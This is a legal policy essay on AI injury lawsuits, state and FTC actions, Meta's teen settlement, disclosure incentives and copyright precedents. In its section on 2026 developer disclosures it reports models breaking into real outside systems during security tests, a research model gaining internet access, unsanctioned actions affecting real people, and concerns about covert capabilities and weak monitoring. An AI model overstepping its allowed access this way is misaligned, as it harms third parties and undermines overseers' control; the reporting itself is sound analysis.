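By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private injury suits, many of them coordinated before one San Francisco court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more that month. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says he died by suicide after ChatGPT convinced him, over three months of philosophical conversations, that life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

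On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Their main allegation is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing that it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share large identical passages and that, with Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. OpenAI has to defend itself in all nine and could win in Kansas but lose in Montana. One state's victory would give the others a reason to hold out for better settlement terms.

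Besides conversations, the states' complaints cover the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The complaints draw on the company's own admissions and on whistleblowers, so such suits may discourage candour about safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. A state judge would find it very hard to decide what would demonstrate alignment, so this demand is more likely to matter in settlement talks than in a judgment. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many rivals lack and that rules should cover the whole industry.

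The FTC moved from asking questions to issuing subpoenas in the same month. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in a consumer protection investigation it began in the summer. The demands reportedly included material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

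The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that kind. Instead, it usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. The main burden on a developer may therefore be two decades of supervision.

### The terms of Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of misleading the public about the harm. The deal came less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland. Fortune (2026) reported that the states had argued for penalties that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced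 limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed over ten years, or roughly $1.2 billion a year for a company with about $200 billion in annual revenue.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, and EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the deal, set out what Meta must do for the next ten years:

- **Age checks.** Within a year Meta must assess the age of every user in the settling states. Tools it buys may wrongly pass as adults at most 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. For Meta's own tools the limits are 7 and 14 per cent in the first year, then 5 and 10 per cent.
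- **Time.** Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps, not counting videos of 22 minutes or more, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except to messages.
- **Design.** Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed, hide like counts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- **Parents.** Only a parent with a linked account can loosen the limits, and that parent can also see whom the teenager is in contact with.
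- **Audit.** An independent auditor gets access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and reports to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

The settlement is also designed to change companies that did not sign it. Meta must pay about $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent duties through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. Meta's limits on teenagers would then become stricter too. The states therefore have a financial reason to press Meta's rivals, and Meta has a competitive one. It has published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to follow it. EFF objects that this spreads age checks across the internet, and that Meta has given up its First Amendment defences of its own choices about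 what teenagers may see.

The deal does not name chatbot developers among Meta's rivals, but several commentators think it puts pressure on them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get five to seven years to work out their approach to children. Bernard and Hendrix found that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. The same legal approach had already won $942 million from Meta before the August settlement, including a $567 million fund that a New Mexico court ordered. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, for a privacy professionals' association, that the settlement introduced a framework lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

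### Speed and precision compared with copyright cases

| Dispute | Time from suit to change | Change | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | 34 days | Parental controls | Nobody; OpenAI made them voluntarily |
| *Garcia* | Same day; 12 months for the ban | Limits on sexual content, then no open-ended chat for minors | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| States against Meta | 34 months | Time limits, age checks, audits | The settling states |
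| Music publishers against Anthropic | 14 months | Keep filters on song lyrics | The publishers, through the court |
| Universal against Udio | 16 months | No downloads of generated songs | Universal, under its contract |

Chatbot companies changed their products faster after injury suits than developers did after copyright suits. One reason is that a company can add an account setting or a filter without retraining a model, whereas copyright owners often object to data the model has already been trained on. Public sympathy probably matters too, because companies face more pressure over a teenager's death than over the copying of a novel.

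Evidence law also affects how risky it is for a company to fix a product quickly. In federal court, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence or a defect by citing a safety measure that the company added after the injury. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not cover strict liability. The Raines, who are suing in California, may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's parental controls as proof that a safer design was possible. OpenAI launched the controls anyway, which suggests that it considered further injuries or more bad publicity a greater risk.

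The quick changes are less precise than the copyright agreements. The agreement on song lyrics covers future models and sets out what Anthropic must do when a publisher reports a failure. OpenAI's promises about "sensitive" conversations set no failure rate, and the company can revise them at any time. In mid-October 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched parental controls, Altman said the company would relax the restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT over mental health concerns because it now had better tools to address them. Meta's settlement is at least as precise as the copyright agreements, but it took the states almost three years to obtain.

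### Visible fixes and effective ones

Critics argue that lawsuits push companies towards changes that look good in court and in the press. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called Character.AI's ban a "good first step" in Nolan (2025), *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, but said it left in place the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also criticised Meta's settlement for relying on parents to police their children, and King pointed out that it leaves infinite scroll unchanged. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't* concluded that Meta had avoided a drastic redesign.

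The facts of *Garcia* support the criticism of parental controls. Setzer's parents saw that something was wrong, took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. But according to the complaint, they did not know what Character.AI was until after he died, and the therapist blamed social media. Parental controls help only if a parent knows which app to worry about and the teenager agrees to link accounts. Limits on teenagers' accounts also don't protect a teenager the system mistakes for an adult. Even if Meta's tools meet the final standard, they could mistake up to 10% of users aged 16 or 17 for adults. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought a determined teenager could find other ways around the limits.

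Meta could catch more of these teenagers by making the age check stricter, but it would then treat more adults as teenagers. EFF notes that the settlement doesn't limit how often this can happen and gives misclassified adults only a right to appeal.

Evidence also points to changes that few users would notice. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model had behaved as intended in 91 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself and chose hard cases, so the figures cannot show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use or whether fewer people came to harm. Character.AI's highly visible ban was also a substantive change, because it removed a core feature for about a tenth of its users.

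The type of legal claim probably influences how a company changes its product. A company accused of deception can protect itself by describing a weak safeguard accurately, while one accused of negligence or defective design gains more from a safeguard that works, because fewer injuries mean fewer claims. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to include "effectiveness obligations", with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. The settlement sets numerical limits for errors in age checks but not for harm. The auditor will have the data to compare the two, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and chatbot developers would not learn which restrictions worked.

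## Whether legal exposure makes developers say less about safety

When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, their complaints cited the company's own admissions about a security incident. Other developers could conclude that they should publish less about their models' failures, or look for fewer of them, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing accounts of such failures that autumn. The clearest evidence that lawsuits change what a company records about its own hazards comes from Meta, whose lawyers advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers.

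### How a test result becomes evidence

Suppose a developer's researchers report that a chatbot's safeguards against discussing suicide weaken in long conversations. If the company releases the chatbot without a warning and a user dies, the family can use the report to prove that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge supports a claim for failure to warn and can justify punitive damages. If the company has also told parents that the chatbot is safe, an attorney general can cite the report in a suit for deception.

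Publishing a safety report would warn users and weaken a claim that the company deceived them. But an injured user's family could still quote the report as an admission that the company sold a product it knew to be defective.

Judges usually dismiss vague praise as sales talk and take specific claims more seriously. An accurate number is safer for a developer than a broad promise of safety. If OpenAI's 91 per cent score for GPT-5 on conversations about suicide and self-harm is accurate, a plaintiff would struggle to call it deceptive, but could restate it as a 9 per cent failure rate that OpenAI knew about.

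A company that never tests for a danger has no report to hand over in a lawsuit. Not knowing about the danger is only a partial defence, because a manufacturer is also liable for dangers it should have known about, and a plaintiff can argue that any competent developer would have tested. But a jury will probably award less for a danger the company missed than for one it concealed, so the company still has a reason not to test.

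### When silence is the cheapest course

A company can compare the expected cost of three choices:

- not testing: h × N
- testing privately: T + h × (F + d × K + (1 − d) × U)
- testing and publishing: T + h × (F + P)

Here h is the chance that the product has the hazard, T the cost of the test and F the cost of a fix. N is the expected liability if the hazard stays in place and the company has no record of it. K, U and P are the liability for injuries that the fix fails to prevent. K applies if plaintiffs can prove that the company knew of the hazard, U if they cannot, and P if the company published the test result. P also includes lost sales and any claims that the publication prompts. The chance that a private finding comes out through discovery, a subpoena or a leak is d.

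Suppose h is 20 per cent, the test costs $1 million, and a $10 million fix prevents half the injuries. N is $40 million, K is $50 million, U is $20 million and P is $40 million. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, under different legal conditions.

| Conditions | Not testing | Testing privately | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that a private finding comes out | **8.0** | 8.8 | 11.0 |
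| Strong privilege cuts that chance to 10% | 8.0 | **7.6** | 11.0 |
| Chance of 50%, and juries punish failure to test (N is $70 million, U is $35 million) | 14.0 | 11.5 | **11.0** |

These figures are invented to illustrate what the company's choice depends on. If the fix prevented every injury, testing would cost $3 million and not testing would cost $8 million, so the company would test even if the finding was certain to come out. Legal exposure discourages testing mainly where the company expects to find a problem it can only partly fix. Many chatbot hazards can only be partly fixed, because safeguards that work in most conversations still fail in some.

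Legal privilege makes it less costly for developers to test privately, but it also removes a reason to publish the results. Publishing costs them the least only when a private finding is likely to come out and juries treat a failure to test as recklessness.

Attorney-client privilege does not normally cover test results. A separate rule protects work prepared because of an expected lawsuit, so a company can ask its lawyers to commission a test under that rule. But the company then cannot easily use the result in its own defence without giving up the protection.

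The model also leaves out the ordinary reasons to test. Developers need to know whether a product works, business customers ask about its safety, and staff want to prevent harm, so a large developer is unlikely to stop testing. It is more likely to drop a follow-up study or leave an awkward result out of a presentation.

### Evidence from AI developers

Some complaints against AI developers use safety statements as the model assumes. The states' suits cite a security incident, which Bernard and Hendrix report involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The states also call OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to use a larger share of its computing power for safety research part of a façade of safety, an allegation they could not make against a developer that had made no such pledge.

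Any claim that such complaints have made an AI developer withhold a safety finding is an inference. Staff and companies have mostly given other reasons for holding material back. Bonifield (2025), citing Wired, wrote in December that at least two OpenAI employees had left over restrictions on research, and that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic downsides. One of them, Tom Cunningham, raised a concern about public relations, writing in a parting message that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

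Competition is the stated reason for the largest known redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to non-public data. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

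A company could give that reason to hide something damaging, but Anthropic left in criticism that a plaintiff would find more useful than data on research speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

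In a review for METR two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

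The public therefore learned that the withheld examples were unfavourable, without seeing them. METR's terms let it disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. These statements limit how much a company can gain by redacting, but METR sees only what a company agrees to show it.

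Securities law gives listed companies a reason to disclose more. A company that sells shares to the public is liable to buyers if its registration statement leaves out an important fact, even by honest mistake. Since it went public, Anthropic has had to consider possible claims from investors over hazards it did not disclose, as well as claims from injured users over those it disclosed.

### What developers published in 2026

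OpenAI disclosed safety problems in 2026 even as the suits and subpoenas accumulated, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not strongly discourage openness. In July its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures by a model built for long tasks. Pre-release tests had missed the failures, and the company paused staff access to the model. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the announcement to the Hugging Face hack and described a new rule that staff must pause a run if they cannot dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

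In October OpenAI faced both the eight states' suits and the FTC's demand for safety records. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which disclosed that a research model had gained limited internet access in September and that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI published this admission within weeks of seeing an earlier one used against it.

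Anthropic was also open about lapses and limitations that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, noted that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. Headings in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* list other admitted problems, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

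Anthropic also kept searching after it found something damaging. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, which the company published on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found some that the scan had missed, including a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and reported no further cases as serious.

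This is good evidence that legal risk did not stop either company from publishing, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because many of the facts would probably have come out anyway. Anthropic had to tell the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and any of them could have gone public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own report on 4 August about tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October and confirmed that in nine of 43 runs the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the model above, d was close to 1 for these incidents, so Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent.

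OpenAI's November account is a better test, because no outside organisation is known to have been about to reveal the September incident. The FTC could demand records of it, but generally has to keep what it collects in an investigation confidential. OpenAI chose to tell the public, but it described the problem together with the fix, which included ending live internet access during frontier training. Its July account had also announced new tests alongside the failures. Companies risk less by admitting a problem they have solved, and outsiders cannot count the unsolved problems that companies keep to themselves.

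### Meta's research on teenagers

A company that studies a hazard built into its product can face leaks and lawsuits, as Meta did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the company's internal research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Lawsuits followed, and in October 2022 a panel of federal judges combined many of them before one court in California.

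The District of Columbia sued Meta separately in 2023. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back, arguing that they contained legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, she described messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. In two documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government enforcers could use those parts. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

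Williams held that Meta had not waived privilege, although its head of global affairs had publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. She ordered disclosure under the crime-fraud exception to privilege, which she read as also covering similar misconduct. She found only probable cause, a low standard, and did not decide that Meta had committed a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

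Two California courts then examined the same documents and reached the opposite result. The federal court found that Meta still had the versions of the research from before and after the advice, so nobody had irreversibly altered evidence. A Los Angeles judge held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish findings, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal ruling, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, summarises both.

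In July 2026 the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order, MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reported. The court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary (2026). In June a federal magistrate judge had again refused to apply the exception, but Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported that Meta had to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck.

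The Chamber argued that lawyers give such advice every day. They warn staff not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, or to write "this is negligence" in a note. Some of this advice makes documents more accurate, but advice to cut a finding because an enforcer might read it has a different purpose. Meta did not dispute before Williams that the researchers' messages were genuine, and the courts disagreed mainly about whether its opponents could read them. The documents are therefore strong evidence that pending lawsuits led lawyers to intervene in safety research at one large company that also develops AI. They do not show how much research Meta abandoned as a result.

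The Los Angeles ruling lets companies keep a lawyer's advice to narrow a study private, but not the study itself. A lawyer who wants to reduce the risk therefore has the most reason to step in before researchers have found anything.

Avoiding research would not have kept Meta out of court. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) describes two cases in which juries concluded that the company had misled users about safety. In the New Mexico case, the witnesses included former Meta safety leader Arturo Béjar and the academic Damon McCoy, and a study of Instagram they had written with a colleague came up at trial. Outsiders can also test a chatbot by talking to it, but a developer's own records matter most for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot easily test.

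### Hospitals that admitted their errors

Doctors have worried for decades that admitting a mistake invites a lawsuit. Most respondents in *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a Malaysian study, said they were ready to disclose errors if the patient was unlikely to sue.

The University of Michigan's health system tried disclosure on a large scale from July 2001, admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. When it found none, it explained why and defended itself against the claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims made before and after the change, between 1995 and 2007.

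| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Kachalia and colleagues caution that a before-and-after comparison cannot prove the programme caused the improvement, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also had its own insurer and often accepted legal responsibility for its doctors, so it could settle more easily than most hospitals. The safest conclusion is that telling patients about errors did not lead to the surge in claims that doctors feared.

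Later studies mostly agree. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared four hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with matched controls, which the Michigan study lacked, and found that liability trends worsened at none of the four. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, reported three serious flaws in the 2018 study's statistics, so its result is less secure than it first appeared. In another study, described in Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*, only 5 per cent of 989 harmful events led to claims or lawsuits.

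Legal protection for admissions has worked less well without an offer of payment. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reports that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. It found that these laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who were not surgeons. Advisory Board (2019) put the increase in the chance of a lawsuit at 46 per cent and explained that an apology can alert a patient to an error. The patient can then find other evidence, so barring the apology protects the doctor very little.

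A study summarised in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* found that malpractice payments were 13 per cent lower in states with apology laws. But *Breaking the Silence* reports that after Pennsylvania passed a disclosure law in 2002, the rate of claims stayed the same and hospitals paid more to settle claims over errors they had disclosed.

AI developers should be cautious about copying Michigan's method. A hospital tells one patient about one injury, usually knows roughly what it would cost to put right, and can offer to pay in the same conversation. A developer that publishes a flaw informs every potential plaintiff and nine state attorneys general at once. The method would fit better where a developer can identify the people it harmed, as Anthropic could when its models entered other organisations' systems.

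### Confidential reports in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. They reported it within United, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing the reports. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

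The programme protects individual pilots from their regulator, but it does not protect airlines from lawsuits by injured passengers, and it excludes accidents. Judges have disagreed about whether reports from airlines' own programmes are privileged when passengers' families seek them. A Florida judge recognised a limited privilege in 1997, and a Kentucky judge refused to in 2008. An AI version might let a developer's staff report near misses to a body without enforcement powers. Concealing the source of a report would be much harder than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

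The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects organisations more directly. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a certified patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs then cannot obtain that analysis in court. They can still obtain medical records and other facts that the hospital keeps for ordinary purposes. Kentucky's highest court held in 2014, and Florida's in 2017, that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold reports that state law required them to keep.

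### Possible remedies and what they would cost

Congress or the courts could create a similar privilege for AI safety tests. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit declined to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have enough other reasons to conduct them. That reasoning fits tests that prevent costly accidents, but it is less convincing for a hazard that the company cannot fix and that mostly harms other people. A privilege would probably lead to more testing of such hazards, but as the model shows, it would also make publication less attractive and deprive injured users of proof. Copying the 2005 Act's distinction would reduce the loss of proof, because the developer could keep its analysis private but would have to produce the test results and the conversations behind them.

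A safe harbour protects a company that discloses information. In 1998 Congress wanted companies to share what they knew about the year 2000 computer bug, so it barred most plaintiffs from using a company's statements about the bug to prove that those statements were true. Plaintiffs had to use other evidence to show that a system was faulty. Under a similar rule for AI incident reports, victims could still sue, and companies would not have to fear having their reports quoted against them. Apology laws suggest that the protection would be modest, because plaintiffs could still use a published report to find other evidence.

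Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a much broader bargain in June 2025. Her bill would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals, such as doctors, use their products, if the developers publish model cards and design specifications. Victims would bear the cost of that protection, and developers could publish documents that reveal little unless someone checked them.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already removes one legal reason to delay a fix, because it bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof of fault. But plaintiffs may cite the measure to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that, and judges commonly hold that the rule does not cover the investigation that led to the fix. A developer can therefore change its model with fairly little legal risk, but the report explaining why may become evidence. Extending the rule to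 such reports would protect the most informative documents, but it would hurt plaintiffs who have no other way to learn what went wrong.

Under mandatory reporting, developers no longer choose whether to disclose, and a company that files a required report does not stand out from its rivals. But a duty to report known hazards also gives developers a reason not to look for them. Unless the law also requires testing, a developer can comply by testing less and so having fewer known hazards to report.

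### What lawsuits bring to light

Supporters of litigation reply that lawsuits have uncovered much of what companies chose not to publish. In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the study without publishing the result. The public learned of it in November 2025 from a court filing by school districts suing the company. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

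Cen and colleagues report that when courts have forced companies to disclose how AI and other automated systems work, clear flaws have often led to settlements. A broad privilege for safety tests would weaken the pressure to settle. In the model, discovery raises d, the chance that a hidden finding comes out, which makes secrecy less valuable.

Privilege limits this effect even when plaintiffs suspect wrongdoing. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to give the *Kadrey* plaintiffs access to a Meta document under the crime-fraud exception, because they had not shown that the alleged crime was still being planned or under way when the document was written.

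In a 2013 article, the law professor Joanna Schwartz used a national survey and 35 interviews with hospital staff who manage risk to test whether the threat of malpractice suits makes hospitals less open. She found that hospitals had become more open with patients despite that threat, and that many used information from the suits to find errors their own reporting systems had missed. Hospitals expect to be sued regularly and usually insure against it, but an AI developer may face a single claim large enough to threaten its survival.

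## What earlier technology lawsuits changed

Since the 1970s, technology companies have faced claims large enough to put them out of business. Film studios, record companies, authors and privacy plaintiffs have sued over video recorders, online music, uploaded videos, scanned books and face recognition. Several defendants changed their products before a final judgment, as AI developers have done. But those earlier defendants could usually remove the disputed material within days or weeks, which a developer cannot do with a trained model.

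### Sony's video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because people used its Betamax recorder to copy films and programmes from television. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and, the greatest threat, an injunction against making and selling the machine. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit held Sony liable and suggested that Sony might pay the studios a continuing royalty.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984 by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's majority opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* borrowed a rule from patent law. A company is not liable merely for selling a product that customers use to infringe, as long as the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch once at a later time was such a use. Many copyright owners, including the main professional sports leagues, did not object to it, and the Court held that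 it was fair use even when the owner did object.

The case concerned one machine, but Stevens's test depended on what a product could do, regardless of how most people used it. Engineers and lawyers could therefore apply it to products invented later. EFF's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc* credits the ruling with protecting the makers of personal computers, CD burners, network routers and the iPod. EFF campaigns for that rule, and some of those products might have survived a stricter one.

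Stevens ended by inviting Congress to look at the technology, since it was "not our job to apply laws that have not yet been written". Congress never imposed a royalty on video recorders. In 1992 it put a small royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media, and in 1998 it required new analogue video recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal.

File-sharing companies later tested how much protection *Sony* gave. Napster kept a central index of its users' files, and federal courts in California held in 2000 and 2001 that it was probably liable for their infringement. Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let users' computers search one another directly, so neither company knew who was copying what. The Ninth Circuit held that *Sony* protected them.

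The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2005. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice David Souter held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, regardless of the product's lawful uses. Both companies had courted Napster's users, and StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Souter treated this as further evidence of intent, but added in a footnote that it would not be enough on its own.

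After *Grokster*, a company could lose *Sony*'s protection through its own marketing and emails. Grokster itself closed within five months of the ruling and agreed to pay $50 million. In 2004 Congress had considered and dropped a bill that would have made companies liable for inducing infringement. The Court then created much the same rule.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the latest change, which narrowed companies' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, which kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading pirated music. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It held that knowing about customers' infringement is not enough to make a company liable,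 and that the company must encourage infringement or tailor a service to it.

The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. The decision does little to protect developers from claims over training, because they copy the works themselves. The closest precedent for training claims is the MP3.com case, in which the company also made its own copies.

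### The award against MP3.com

In January 2000 the start-up MP3.com launched a service that let people listen over the internet to CDs they already owned. The company bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers. A customer put a disc in a computer for a few seconds to prove ownership, and could then play MP3.com's copy from anywhere. Ten record companies sued nine days after the launch.

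Judge Rakoff (2000), in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, rejected MP3.com's fair use defence. He called such services innovative but not transformative, because they only moved the same recordings to another medium. MP3.com argued that its service could only increase CD sales. He replied that increasing CD sales did not entitle the company to take over the market for licensing online music, even if the labels had not yet entered that market. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about training licences in the Ross case 26 years later.

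MP3.com switched off the labels' music on 10 May 2000, 12 days after losing on liability. Four of the five major music groups then settled for a reported $20 million each, while Universal went to trial over damages. On 6 September, Judge Rakoff found the infringement wilful and set damages at $25,000 per CD. He had already refused to count each song separately, for reasons he gave in August (Rakoff, 2000).

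CNNfn's *told to pay label* (2000) reported that MP3.com put the number of Universal CDs at 4,700 and Universal put it at 10,000. The award would have been about $118 million by MP3.com's number or $250 million by Universal's. A lawyer for MP3.com had said that anything above $500 per CD would be a virtual "death sentence". According to Out-Law, a legal news service, Rakoff feared that too low a figure would tempt other internet companies to break the law.

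MP3.com never paid either sum. In November Universal asked for a judgment of $53.4 million, and MP3.com did not oppose it. IT World Canada reported that $50 million of this was damages and the rest legal fees. The two sides ended the case with a judgment because the other labels' settlements entitled those labels to extra money in some circumstances. *Waiting for Godot Com*, in the music trade publication Hits Daily Double, reported that MP3.com and Universal avoided the word "settlement" so as not to trigger those clauses.

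MP3.com's annual report for 2000 (*Form 10-K*) recorded a $170 million charge for the disputes. At the year-end share price implied by the report, the company was worth about $246 million, slightly less than the award Universal had wanted at Rakoff's rate.

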